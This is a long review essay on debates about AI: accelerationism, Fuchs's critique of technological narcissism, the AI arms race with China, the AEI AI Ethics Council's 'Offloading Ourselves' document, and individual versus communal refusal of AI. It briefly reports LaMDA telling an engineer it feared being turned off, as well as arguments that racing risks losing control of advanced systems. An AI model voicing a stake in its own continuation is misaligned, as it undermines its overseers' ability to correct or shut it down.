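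Her longer explanation goes back to the 2010s. The investor Peter Thiel distinguished "definite" optimists, who plan a particular future and work towards it, from "indefinite" ones, who merely expect things to improve. Asparouhova thought Silicon Valley had been full of indefinite optimists. One programmer offered a homeless man in New York a choice between $100 and coding lessons. The man chose the lessons and they built a ridesharing app together, but two years later he was still homeless and no longer coding. After the 2016 election the public turned on the industry, and its members looked for a purpose. Some campaigned for responsible technology, while others took up housing, nuclear energy or San Francisco's local politics. Asparouhova welcomed e/acc as an overdue corrective because it restored builders' confidence when many of them had also learned some humility.

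The essay describes a mood convincingly but does less to show that the mood is a good guide to AI. Asparouhova admitted that e/acc has no agenda and may not provide the roadmap that definite optimists need, which by Thiel's test puts it close to the optimism she criticised. Perez's cycle also ends in repair. People could learn from a railway crash because most of them survived it, but the signatories feared a disaster that would leave nobody to learn from it. Their caution also had a precedent in 1974, when leading biologists called for a voluntary halt to some experiments with recombinant DNA before anyone had been harmed. The research resumed under guidelines and flourished.

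### The wish to be replaced

In *Narcissistic Depressive Technoscience* (2024), Thomas Fuchs, professor of philosophy and psychiatry at Heidelberg, applied the clinical idea of narcissism to technological ambition. He argued that modern people swing between feeling all-powerful and feeling worthless, and that both feelings belong to one condition. A narcissist builds up a grand image of himself to cover an inner emptiness and collapses into shame when the image fails. Fuchs thought Western culture had done something similar since it lost its belief in a God who looked kindly on human beings, and that it now seeks its reflection in intelligent machines.

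Fuchs borrowed the term "Promethean shame" from the philosopher Günther Anders, who used it in 1956 for the embarrassment people feel beside their own superior products. Fuchs uses it to explain how pride in making AI can turn into a wish to give way to it. He argues that if we think of ourselves as algorithms, we will sooner or later think of ourselves as obsolete. Some transhumanists hope to upload their minds to computers. The roboticist Hans Moravec went further and wrote of humanity "usurped by its own artificial progeny".

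Asparouhova saw the technologists' low spirits as a loss of nerve that renewed ambition might cure, while Fuchs considered that ambition part of the problem. His diagnosis does not apply to an engineer who wants to build reactors or housing. It fits e/acc better on one point that Asparouhova's essay does not discuss. The movement's founders wrote in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (2022) that it had no particular allegiance to biology as the basis of intelligence and life. An AI ethics council rejected this kind of posthumanism in 2026.

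Fuchs proposed a humanism based on the living body. He argued that feeling begins in an organism's effort to keep itself alive, so "only what can die can fear". In 2022, Google's LaMDA model wrote to an engineer that it was afraid of being turned off, which Fuchs considered a repeated cliché from science fiction. He also argued that people need others who are physically present and can resist and surprise them, and that a therapy chatbot cannot do this. Some users of Woebot, one such chatbot, said they believed it liked them.

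Fuchs wrote that machines give us no cause for shame because AI performs well only on "narrowly defined tasks", such as playing Go. That part of his reassurance is out of date, since current models write software, prove theorems and discuss Pascal. If a person's worth depended on outperforming machines, the case for shame would be stronger now than in 2024. His better argument is that a person's worth never depended on this, because a parent or a friend matters to us as a living person and not as whoever performs some function best. No advance in AI would weaken this argument, although it doesn't help a translator who has lost her job to earn a living. His claim that only living things can feel is a philosophical thesis that many philosophers of mind reject.

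### Accelerationists in government

Late in 2023 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who had taken up the e/acc label, published a "Techno-Optimist Manifesto". He believed that markets and technology form a machine that "spirals continuously upward", provided people keep accelerating it. Samuel Matlack, the journal's managing editor, opened *Why the Progress Debate Goes Nowhere* (2025) by imagining a dial marked "Progress" in Andreessen's brain, which the manifesto had turned up to the maximum. The image illustrates the problem with Andreessen's view well, because a dial can only go up or down, which leaves no way to ask for more vaccines and fewer slot machines.

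By January 2025 the accelerationists had allies in power. Heads of several of the largest technology companies stood behind Donald Trump at his second inauguration, and some religious conservatives hoped to gain from the new friendship. *A New Fusionism*, published in First Things, called for a union of "right-wing progressives and social conservatives". Katherine Boyle, a partner in Andreessen's firm, proposed an alliance between technology and the family, in which remote work and cheaper education would make it easier to raise children.

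Ehrett (2026), in *The Tech–Trad Alliance*, wrote that the alliance had collapsed after about a year. Technology companies were getting what they wanted, he argued, while access to abortion pills had expanded and online gambling had spread. He thought the public and its government could hardly be further apart on AI. He concluded that the collapse was inevitable because the two sides hold rival visions of what a human person is, and that AI accelerationism had exposed the conflict.

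Vice President J. D. Vance had denied this in March 2025, when he told a summit sponsored by Andreessen's firm that it was "wrong" to think technologists and populists must come into conflict, as Walter Russell Mead reported. Vance had an obvious interest in saying so, but Ehrett did overstate his case. Several of Ehrett's grievances show only that social conservatives lost policy arguments, as junior coalition partners usually do. An earlier essay in the journal, *Can There Be a Conservative Futurism?*, also suggests that traditionalists can want technology on their own terms. It rejected the retreat to a pastoral past and called for research into lasting building materials and for communities to govern Internet infrastructure as a public utility.

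In autumn 2026 accelerationism lost support among the people building the most advanced AI. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown in September, and Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed him. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposed outside testing, government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He still opposed a general pause. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture". Asparouhova had recorded the same suspicion about OpenAI nearly three years earlier. The suspicion has some basis, because large companies can afford compulsory assessments more easily than small ones. But a rule requiring developers to wait after each big advance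 would affect the leading companies first.

### The security dilemma

Opponents of a slowdown can argue that China will not slow down, even if they give up every claim about the benefits of AI. Andreessen has called Chinese dominance "the single greatest risk of AI". Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, attended the inauguration and the next day bought a full-page ad in The Washington Post telling Trump that America "Must Win the AI War". Robert Bellafiore, managing director for policy at the Foundation for American Innovation, thought it a mistake to dismiss such talk as public relations, and in *Eat Your AI Slop or China Wins* (2025) he found the argument's implications grim.

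He started from the security dilemma, which the political scientist Robert Jervis described in 1978. Two neighbouring states may each want only to be safe, but neither can be sure what the other intends. If one arms as a precaution, the other cannot tell whether it is preparing to attack, so it arms as well, which seems to confirm the first state's fears. Both end up poorer and in more danger than if neither had armed, although each acted reasonably.

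Bellafiore extended the security dilemma from weapons to technology in general. A country that falls behind in AI or biotechnology may be at its rival's mercy, so each must adopt whatever the other might. Unlike the original dilemma, where the danger comes from the neighbour, the "technological security dilemma" also leads a country to harm its own people, since the technology it adopts may take away their jobs, skills and traditions and strengthen the state against them. A country could therefore win the race and still lose much of what it was trying to defend. Bellafiore recalled Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon*, whose people destroy their machines and survive only because Butler placed them in a remote valley that no enemy could reach.

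On this view, the usual debate over AI hardly matters. Bellafiore wrote that even if chatbots left people helpless and unemployed, the logic of the race would still require America to build them faster. Altman had argued for an American-led AI over an authoritarian one, saying "there is no third option". Bellafiore agreed that a world under Chinese digital surveillance would be a nightmare, and asked whether a nation can keep both its technological lead and its humanity for long.

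The dilemma is easier to escape than this suggests. Jervis was mainly interested in when states escape it, and he argued that they can cooperate more easily when defence is cheaper than attack and when each side can tell the other's defensive weapons from offensive ones. Reliable information about the other side may be enough to stop the race if each would prefer joint restraint even to a lead of its own. If each would rather be ahead, they need an agreement they can verify and enforce. Nobody has yet shown that governments could verify limits on AI as they once counted missiles, but this is a practical problem that inspectors and engineers can work on.

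China's conduct also complicates the race argument. Bellafiore quoted two executives of the defence software company Palantir, who wrote that America's adversaries would not pause for "theatrical debates" about technology. But Zeng (2025), in *ChatGPT as a security threat*, found that ChatGPT's success made China anxious about its ideological and regime security as well as about falling behind, and that it responded by regulating generative AI. Beijing's motive was control rather than concern for its people's humanity, but it still judged that it could restrict the technology at home while competing in the race.

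Racing may not even make America more secure. *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security*, in AI Frontiers, argues that if AI far beyond human ability promised America a decisive military advantage, China would have to treat the project as a threat to its existence and might act before it was finished. It argues that racing would also make the winner more likely to lose control of its own system. In *The New Atlantis*, Drexel's *The AI Genetics Revolution Is Coming* (2025) calls fears of losing control "abstract and indistinct" and argues that readers are worrying about the wrong arms race with China and should turn their attention to genetics.

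The race argument is weakest when applied to the slop in Bellafiore's title. An army may need AI that finds flaws in software or guides drones, but it does not need children to have chatbot companions or adults to watch endless generated video. A country could restrict those products and keep building the others. It could not separate them completely, because the same models often serve both purposes and consumer subscriptions help pay for the computing. Even so, a government could work out how much revenue and research a restriction would sacrifice, and compare that loss with the harm it would prevent.

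## Which uses of AI to refuse, 2023–2026

Governments that restrict only some AI products have to decide which ones, as do schools, families and workers. Brian J. A. Boyd, a Catholic theologian, has written three relevant pieces for *The New Atlantis*. In the first, *B.S. Jobs and the Coming Crisis of Meaning* (2023), he asked what people lose when software acts for them. ChatGPT could suggest a restaurant, but AutoGPT, a newer program built on it, might use the customer's email address to try to book the table.

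Boyd borrowed the anthropologist David Graeber's idea that people value work partly for "the pleasure of being the cause", which comes from making a plan and seeing it happen. He feared that AI agents would take this pleasure from most workers and leave control to a few. Uber drivers already get their passengers and routes from a phone, and Boyd expected dozens of other trades to shrink in the same way to odd jobs that software could not yet do. He wanted local and even personal ownership of the agents. That would address only part of his complaint, because a travel agent who owned the software that replaced her would keep the income but no longer plan the trips.

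### Amistics

Boyd's next essay, *Why We Need Amistics for AI* (2024), borrowed its key word from Neal Stephenson's novel *Seveneves*. Amistics means the choices a culture makes about which technologies to adopt and which to refuse. In the novel, every culture makes such choices, but most do so without noticing. The word alludes to the Amish, who judge each device by whether it fits their rule of life. According to an essay in Prospect, Amish woodworkers use sophisticated compressed-air tools, and church elders discuss how a new technology is likely to affect family, community and spiritual life before they settle on an experiment or a compromise.

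Boyd contrasted this with the ethics codes of AI companies. OpenAI wrote in its charter that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity", and Google promised that its AI would be socially beneficial. Boyd argued that companies with products for everyone need principles this broad and bland. A particular school or family cannot use them to decide what to do, because the answer depends on what its members think a good life is.

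He tested the argument on the best universal scheme he knew. The Meaning Alignment Institute, with money from OpenAI, had a chatbot interview 500 people about hard questions, such as how ChatGPT should answer a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. The chatbot kept asking questions until it could write down the value behind a person's answer, such as "religious adherence". Other participants then voted on which of two values was wiser in a given situation, and the researchers combined the votes into a "moral graph". Eighty-nine percent of participants agreed that the graph represented their own value fairly, even if a different value had won.

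Boyd admired the work but thought it left power with whoever frames the options. In one sample dialogue, a parent said that his son hated taking Ritalin and was bored in school, and the model's response was a question about what a good day at school would look like. Boyd might have told a fellow father to take the boy out of that school, and he doubted that OpenAI would risk the headlines that such advice from ChatGPT could bring. A company that fears bad publicity has a reason to steer users away from some kinds of advice, though one dialogue is weak evidence of what the model would never say.

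Boyd proposed that communities with a shared idea of the good make their own decisions, and that developers build several AIs, each trained in one tradition, such as Orthodox Judaism or classical liberalism. The problem of framing would recur on a smaller scale, because Orthodox Jews also disagree with one another and somebody would have to choose whose version the model learned. Boyd conceded that many institutions have no shared idea of the good. A public school superintendent, for instance, may answer to too many groups to have a coherent view of what education is for.

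The Amish example has a drawback that Boyd did not discuss. Amish children normally leave school after the eighth grade, so one generation's choices limit the next generation's options. Boyd wanted children to grow up able to decide for themselves which technologies help them live well, and a community strict enough to keep a technology out may not give them that freedom.

### A council without a president

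In November 2023, weeks after President Biden signed an executive order on AI, M. Anthony Mills proposed a public body to consider whether the purposes AI serves are worth pursuing, in *A President's Council on Artificial Intelligence*. Mills thought politicians of both parties were reflexively turning to regulation, but regulators ask whether people can use a product safely and fairly. His model was Kass's bioethics council. In its 2002 report on cloning, the members unanimously opposed cloning to produce children but split on cloning for research, with seven in favour and ten against. Mills valued that they published and explained their disagreement.

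No president has set up such a council, but the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank better known for defending free markets, launched one on 23 February 2026, with Mills at its head. Gervasini (2026) reported in *Council on AI ethics formed to balance innovation with human dignity* that Mills said at the launch that its intended audience included parents, teachers and business leaders as well as lawmakers. It makes sense for the council to seek a wider audience, because it does not report to a president who could act on its advice, as Kass's council did.

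The American Enterprise Institute's *AI Ethics Council* page lists nineteen members, including theologians, law professors, an engineer and an Air Force officer. Ari Schulman is also a member, so his journal's publication of the council's founding document is not an independent endorsement. Boyd, who wrote the document, works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter asking for a pause in AI development. The journal printed both men's affiliations alongside the text.

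### Starting from unease

The founding document, *Offloading Ourselves* (2026), to which Bill Drexel and Matt Elmore contributed, opens with scenes meant to unsettle the reader. A pastor explains that the sermon fell flat because AI wrote it in a busy week, and a companion app tells its user that further affection requires a more expensive subscription. Boyd cites Kass's "wisdom of repugnance" and treats the reader's discomfort as a reason to stop and think. He claims less for repugnance than Kass did in 1997, writing that gut feelings "may provoke more than they prove", and he does not put the burden of argument on people who lack them.

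Boyd sets out five assumptions. People become what they repeatedly do, so he looks at habits more than single acts. They are rational but depend on one another, so care from people who are physically present is especially important. They need some idea of a good life to act well, though the council does not choose one for them. The council does reject the hope of merging with machines or giving way to them. Finally, a technology that a whole culture adopts can become second nature, until people hardly notice what it has changed.

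If people get used to almost anything, as Boyd assumes, their unease will fade whether or not it was justified, and a generation that grows up with AI friends may never feel it. This is a problem for a method that relies on unease, and Boyd treats it as a reason to ask his questions now. People can also disagree about the same use of AI at the same time. Boyd retells a published conversation between Celeste, who is 66, twice divorced and happy with a ChatGPT boyfriend she calls Max, and her adult son Ernie, who is troubled by Max. Boyd asks where to draw the line and why, but he cannot tell from unease alone which of the two to believe.

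The document recommends no regulation. *AI and the Crisis of 'Classical Liberalism'*, a response by the magazine Compact, linked this restraint to growing tension on the American right between religious conservatives and accelerationists. It added that the council's arguments could easily support a ban on superintelligence, much as Kass had influenced the attempt to ban human cloning.

### What offloading costs

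The document's title refers to cognitive offloading, which means using a tool to reduce the mental work of a task. People have done this since they began writing things down. Boyd asks which kinds of thinking matter only for their result and which are worth doing for their own sake.

Boyd contrasts Mark Zuckerberg's view of cognitive advantage with Frederick Douglass's. Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, told investors in 2025 that people without AI glasses would probably be at a "pretty significant cognitive disadvantage" compared with their colleagues and competitors. Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, said in an 1894 speech honouring a new school for the descendants of slaves that to deny people education is to deny them "the means of freedom". Boyd concludes that Zuckerberg values knowledge as an instrument, while Douglass values it for itself. Douglass's words fit this conclusion awkwardly,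 since a means of freedom is also an instrument. The two men differ more clearly over what knowledge is for, since Zuckerberg was thinking of competition and Douglass of self-government. By Douglass's standard, a tool does some good if it helps a student understand algebra, but not if it hands over the answers.

Boyd also cites Ethan Mollick, a Wharton School professor who in 2024 published an upbeat book about working with AI. By late 2025, Mollick feared that people were getting polished work from AI without taking any part in making it, and he asked how anyone could then learn a field well enough to check that work.

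Boyd's evidence that offloading weakens people's abilities is thin. He mentions research suggesting that people who depend on GPS have less grey matter in the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory, but people with a poor sense of direction may rely on GPS more. He also reports that students in an honours college at the University of Tulsa almost never cheated with AI. Their teacher, Jennifer Frey, said this was because they felt their own humanity was at stake, but students who choose such a college are not typical. Adults also notice that they are losing skills. In *Stack Underflow* (2026), Jarett Malouf describes software engineers as managers of an AI coding tool and asks how he can manage work he is forgetting how to do.

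Boyd's one large data set comes from Anthropic, which examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week of December 2025. He writes that the potential for "severe disempowerment" appeared once in every few thousand conversations, and milder cases in about 1 in 60. Anthropic gives separate rates for three kinds of risk. It found severe potential for false beliefs in about 1 in 1,300 conversations, for value judgements that were not the user's own in 1 in 2,100, and for actions against the user's values in 1 in 6,000. Boyd's figure for severe cases therefore understates the rate for false beliefs, but his figure for milder cases is about right for each of the three kinds. All these numbers count conversations that another AI model identified as risky, not people who came to harm.

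The study's figures also don't measure the loss of skills. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), who report them in *Who's in Charge?*, state that losing a skill is not necessarily disempowering, giving the example of a person who forgets how to navigate by the stars after getting GPS. Boyd uses almost the same example to make the opposite point. He describes Polynesian voyagers who still cross the Pacific without instruments, and hopes readers will wonder what they themselves have traded away. The low rates in the study cannot show which of them is right.

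They do bear on his method, however. Users gave conversations with moderate or severe potential higher ratings than usual. Some people who sent a partner or relative messages that Claude had drafted soon regretted it, and a common complaint was "it wasn't me". But those who had come to believe something false mostly continued to approve. Many of the people at risk therefore felt no unease while it could still have helped them. This gives some support to sons like Ernie who worry about someone else's habits, but it does not show that Celeste is deceived.

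Anthropic also found that about 9.5% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle showed some potential for disempowerment, compared with almost none on software development. People who want to refuse particular uses of AI can treat this difference as a rough guide to where to start.

### A prisoner and a student

Boyd pairs two stories about algorithms and people's power to act. Calvin Alexander, seventy years old, nearly blind and in a wheelchair, was more than halfway through a twenty-year sentence for drug offences in Louisiana and had a clean disciplinary record. Two months before his parole hearing, officials told him he was no longer eligible because a scoring system called TIGER had rated his risk of reoffending too high. The state had created the score to help decide which freed prisoners most needed job training or counselling. Since 2024 prisoners have needed a good score to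 get a hearing, and Alexander could do nothing in prison to change his.

Boyd admits that TIGER is a simple algorithm, different in kind from a modern AI system. The case is weaker evidence about AI than its place in the document suggests, since a rule on paper could have shut Alexander out just as firmly. A language model could at least have read the years of good conduct that the score left out. Even then, nobody would have had to face Alexander and give reasons, and Boyd's argument is stronger when he quotes the philosopher John Tasioulas on "a human right to a human decision".

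That right may not be worth much if the human only signs off on the AI's decision. Boyd discusses Maven, an American system that uses AI to identify military targets. An operator approves each strike, but news reports suggest that they have far too little time to check the information, which in Boyd's view makes them a button-pusher.

The second story concerns Hannah Alice Simon, a blind undergraduate at Notre Dame. ChatGPT writes practice problems and solutions in a format her screen reader can read, and she credits it with letting her succeed in required science and mathematics courses. An app describes whatever she points her phone at. Delivery robots bring her food, so she doesn't have to ask a friend or a stranger for help with every meal. Boyd calls the story good news but wonders whether a society that admires such independence will value kindness less. Simon had already answered much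 of this worry, since she still goes out to eat with her friends.

A third case in the document is harder to classify. The writer Meghan O'Rourke, who has a chronic illness, found that ChatGPT restored her ability to act by taking over tasks that exhausted her. But as she taught it to imitate her style, she began to feel that a ghost was controlling her fingers. She had the same illness and used the same program throughout, and there was no obvious moment when the help became a substitute.

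### Refusing together or alone

Clare Coffey is much more willing than the council to refuse uses of AI. On 25 May 2026 Pope Leo XIV presented his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*. Scientific American's *The pope is warning about AI* (2026) describes it as a treatise of about 40,000 words that calls for AI to be "disarmed" but not rejected. Four days later, in *The Future Belongs to Those Who Resist It* (2026), Coffey praised the encyclical's opening image of families rebuilding the wall of Jerusalem section by section, but was frustrated by its treatment of chatbots. Leo had written that simulated friendship can be "at times genuinely helpful" and may mislead "less discerning users". Coffey considered it "grotesquely disordered" to seek companionship from a machine, however well the user understands the software. She argued that lonely people need firm rules most because they are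 least able to rely on their own discernment.

Coffey compared AI to the smartphone, which she called a technology of ubiquity. Looking at a phone for five minutes isn't wrong, but people did it billions of times and came to depend on phones for their friendships and errands. By the time they disliked the result, it was too late for more than "rearguard action". Coffey therefore wants schools, families, reading groups and other small communities to ban new technologies from the activities those technologies degrade, and to hold their members to the ban.

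Coffey is not asking for total abstinence, and even expects some of these groups to use Claude for their mailing lists. An article in Mere Orthodoxy complains that some critics urge people to give up AI entirely, as if it were a single technology that did one bad thing, but this doesn't apply to her. She is a little hard on Leo, though. Although the encyclical lacks the explicit prohibition she wants, the passage she quotes goes on to warn that people may lose the desire for real relationships. Another Mere Orthodoxy article, itself critical of the encyclical, includes a call for politics to slow things down and protect communities' chance to take part.

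*AI Is Not the Culprit*, a religious objection to this whole approach published in *First Things*, argues that people are addicted to their devices because they dislike contemplating the world and God, and that giving up the devices will not cure the dislike. That may be true of some people, but Coffey's account of the smartphone does not depend on any such vice, since people can slide into a habit simply because everyone around them has it.

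In *You Don't Have to Use AI* (2026), Brad East makes the case for individual refusal. He recommends the example of Bartleby, the clerk in Herman Melville's story who answers orders with "I would prefer not to". He thinks many people use AI out of a vague sense of obligation, and reminds them that they may decline without giving a reason. The journalist Derek Thompson had compared people who dismissed AI after trying an early ChatGPT to someone who tried a cell phone in 1989 and concluded that today's smartphones don't work. East replied that a person who had stayed away from phones ever since would have missed a lot, but would now look prophetic.

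If Coffey is right about ubiquity, East's option protects less than he suggests. A woman who writes her own letters keeps her skill whatever her neighbours do, but her refusal does not stop her pastor from reading out an AI sermon, and it would not have got Calvin Alexander his hearing. Refusal is also harder to keep up alone. Boyd observed in 2024 that a child's plea that everyone else has a phone is less persuasive when the child's friends don't have one. East's experience as a teacher supports Boyd's point. He reports on his blog, *Resident Theologian*, that students rarely complain about his strict rules on technology in class and that most thank him for them. The rules apply to the whole class, so no student has to be the only one without a screen.

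Refusing AI is hardest at work. East grants that abstainers lose something, but he does not mention that Bartleby loses his post and dies in prison. A translator who turns down AI may lose her clients to others who use it, and a reading group cannot protect her. She is in much the same position as a country that fears refusal would let China win, because her restraint benefits competitors who do not share it. Employers, professional bodies or governments would have to change the terms for everyone. Boyd reported one modest proposal of this kind from the economists Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and Simon Johnson. The United States taxes payrolls but not investment in software and robots, which favours companies that replace people. Taxing the two more evenly would reduce the pressure to replace workers without banning anything.

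Shared rules can also hurt the people AI helps most. A class that bans chatbots would have to either exempt Simon or take away the tool that made mathematics accessible to her. Its members would then have to decide whether a student as ill as O'Rourke has an equal claim to an exemption, and what to tell a student who is merely tired.
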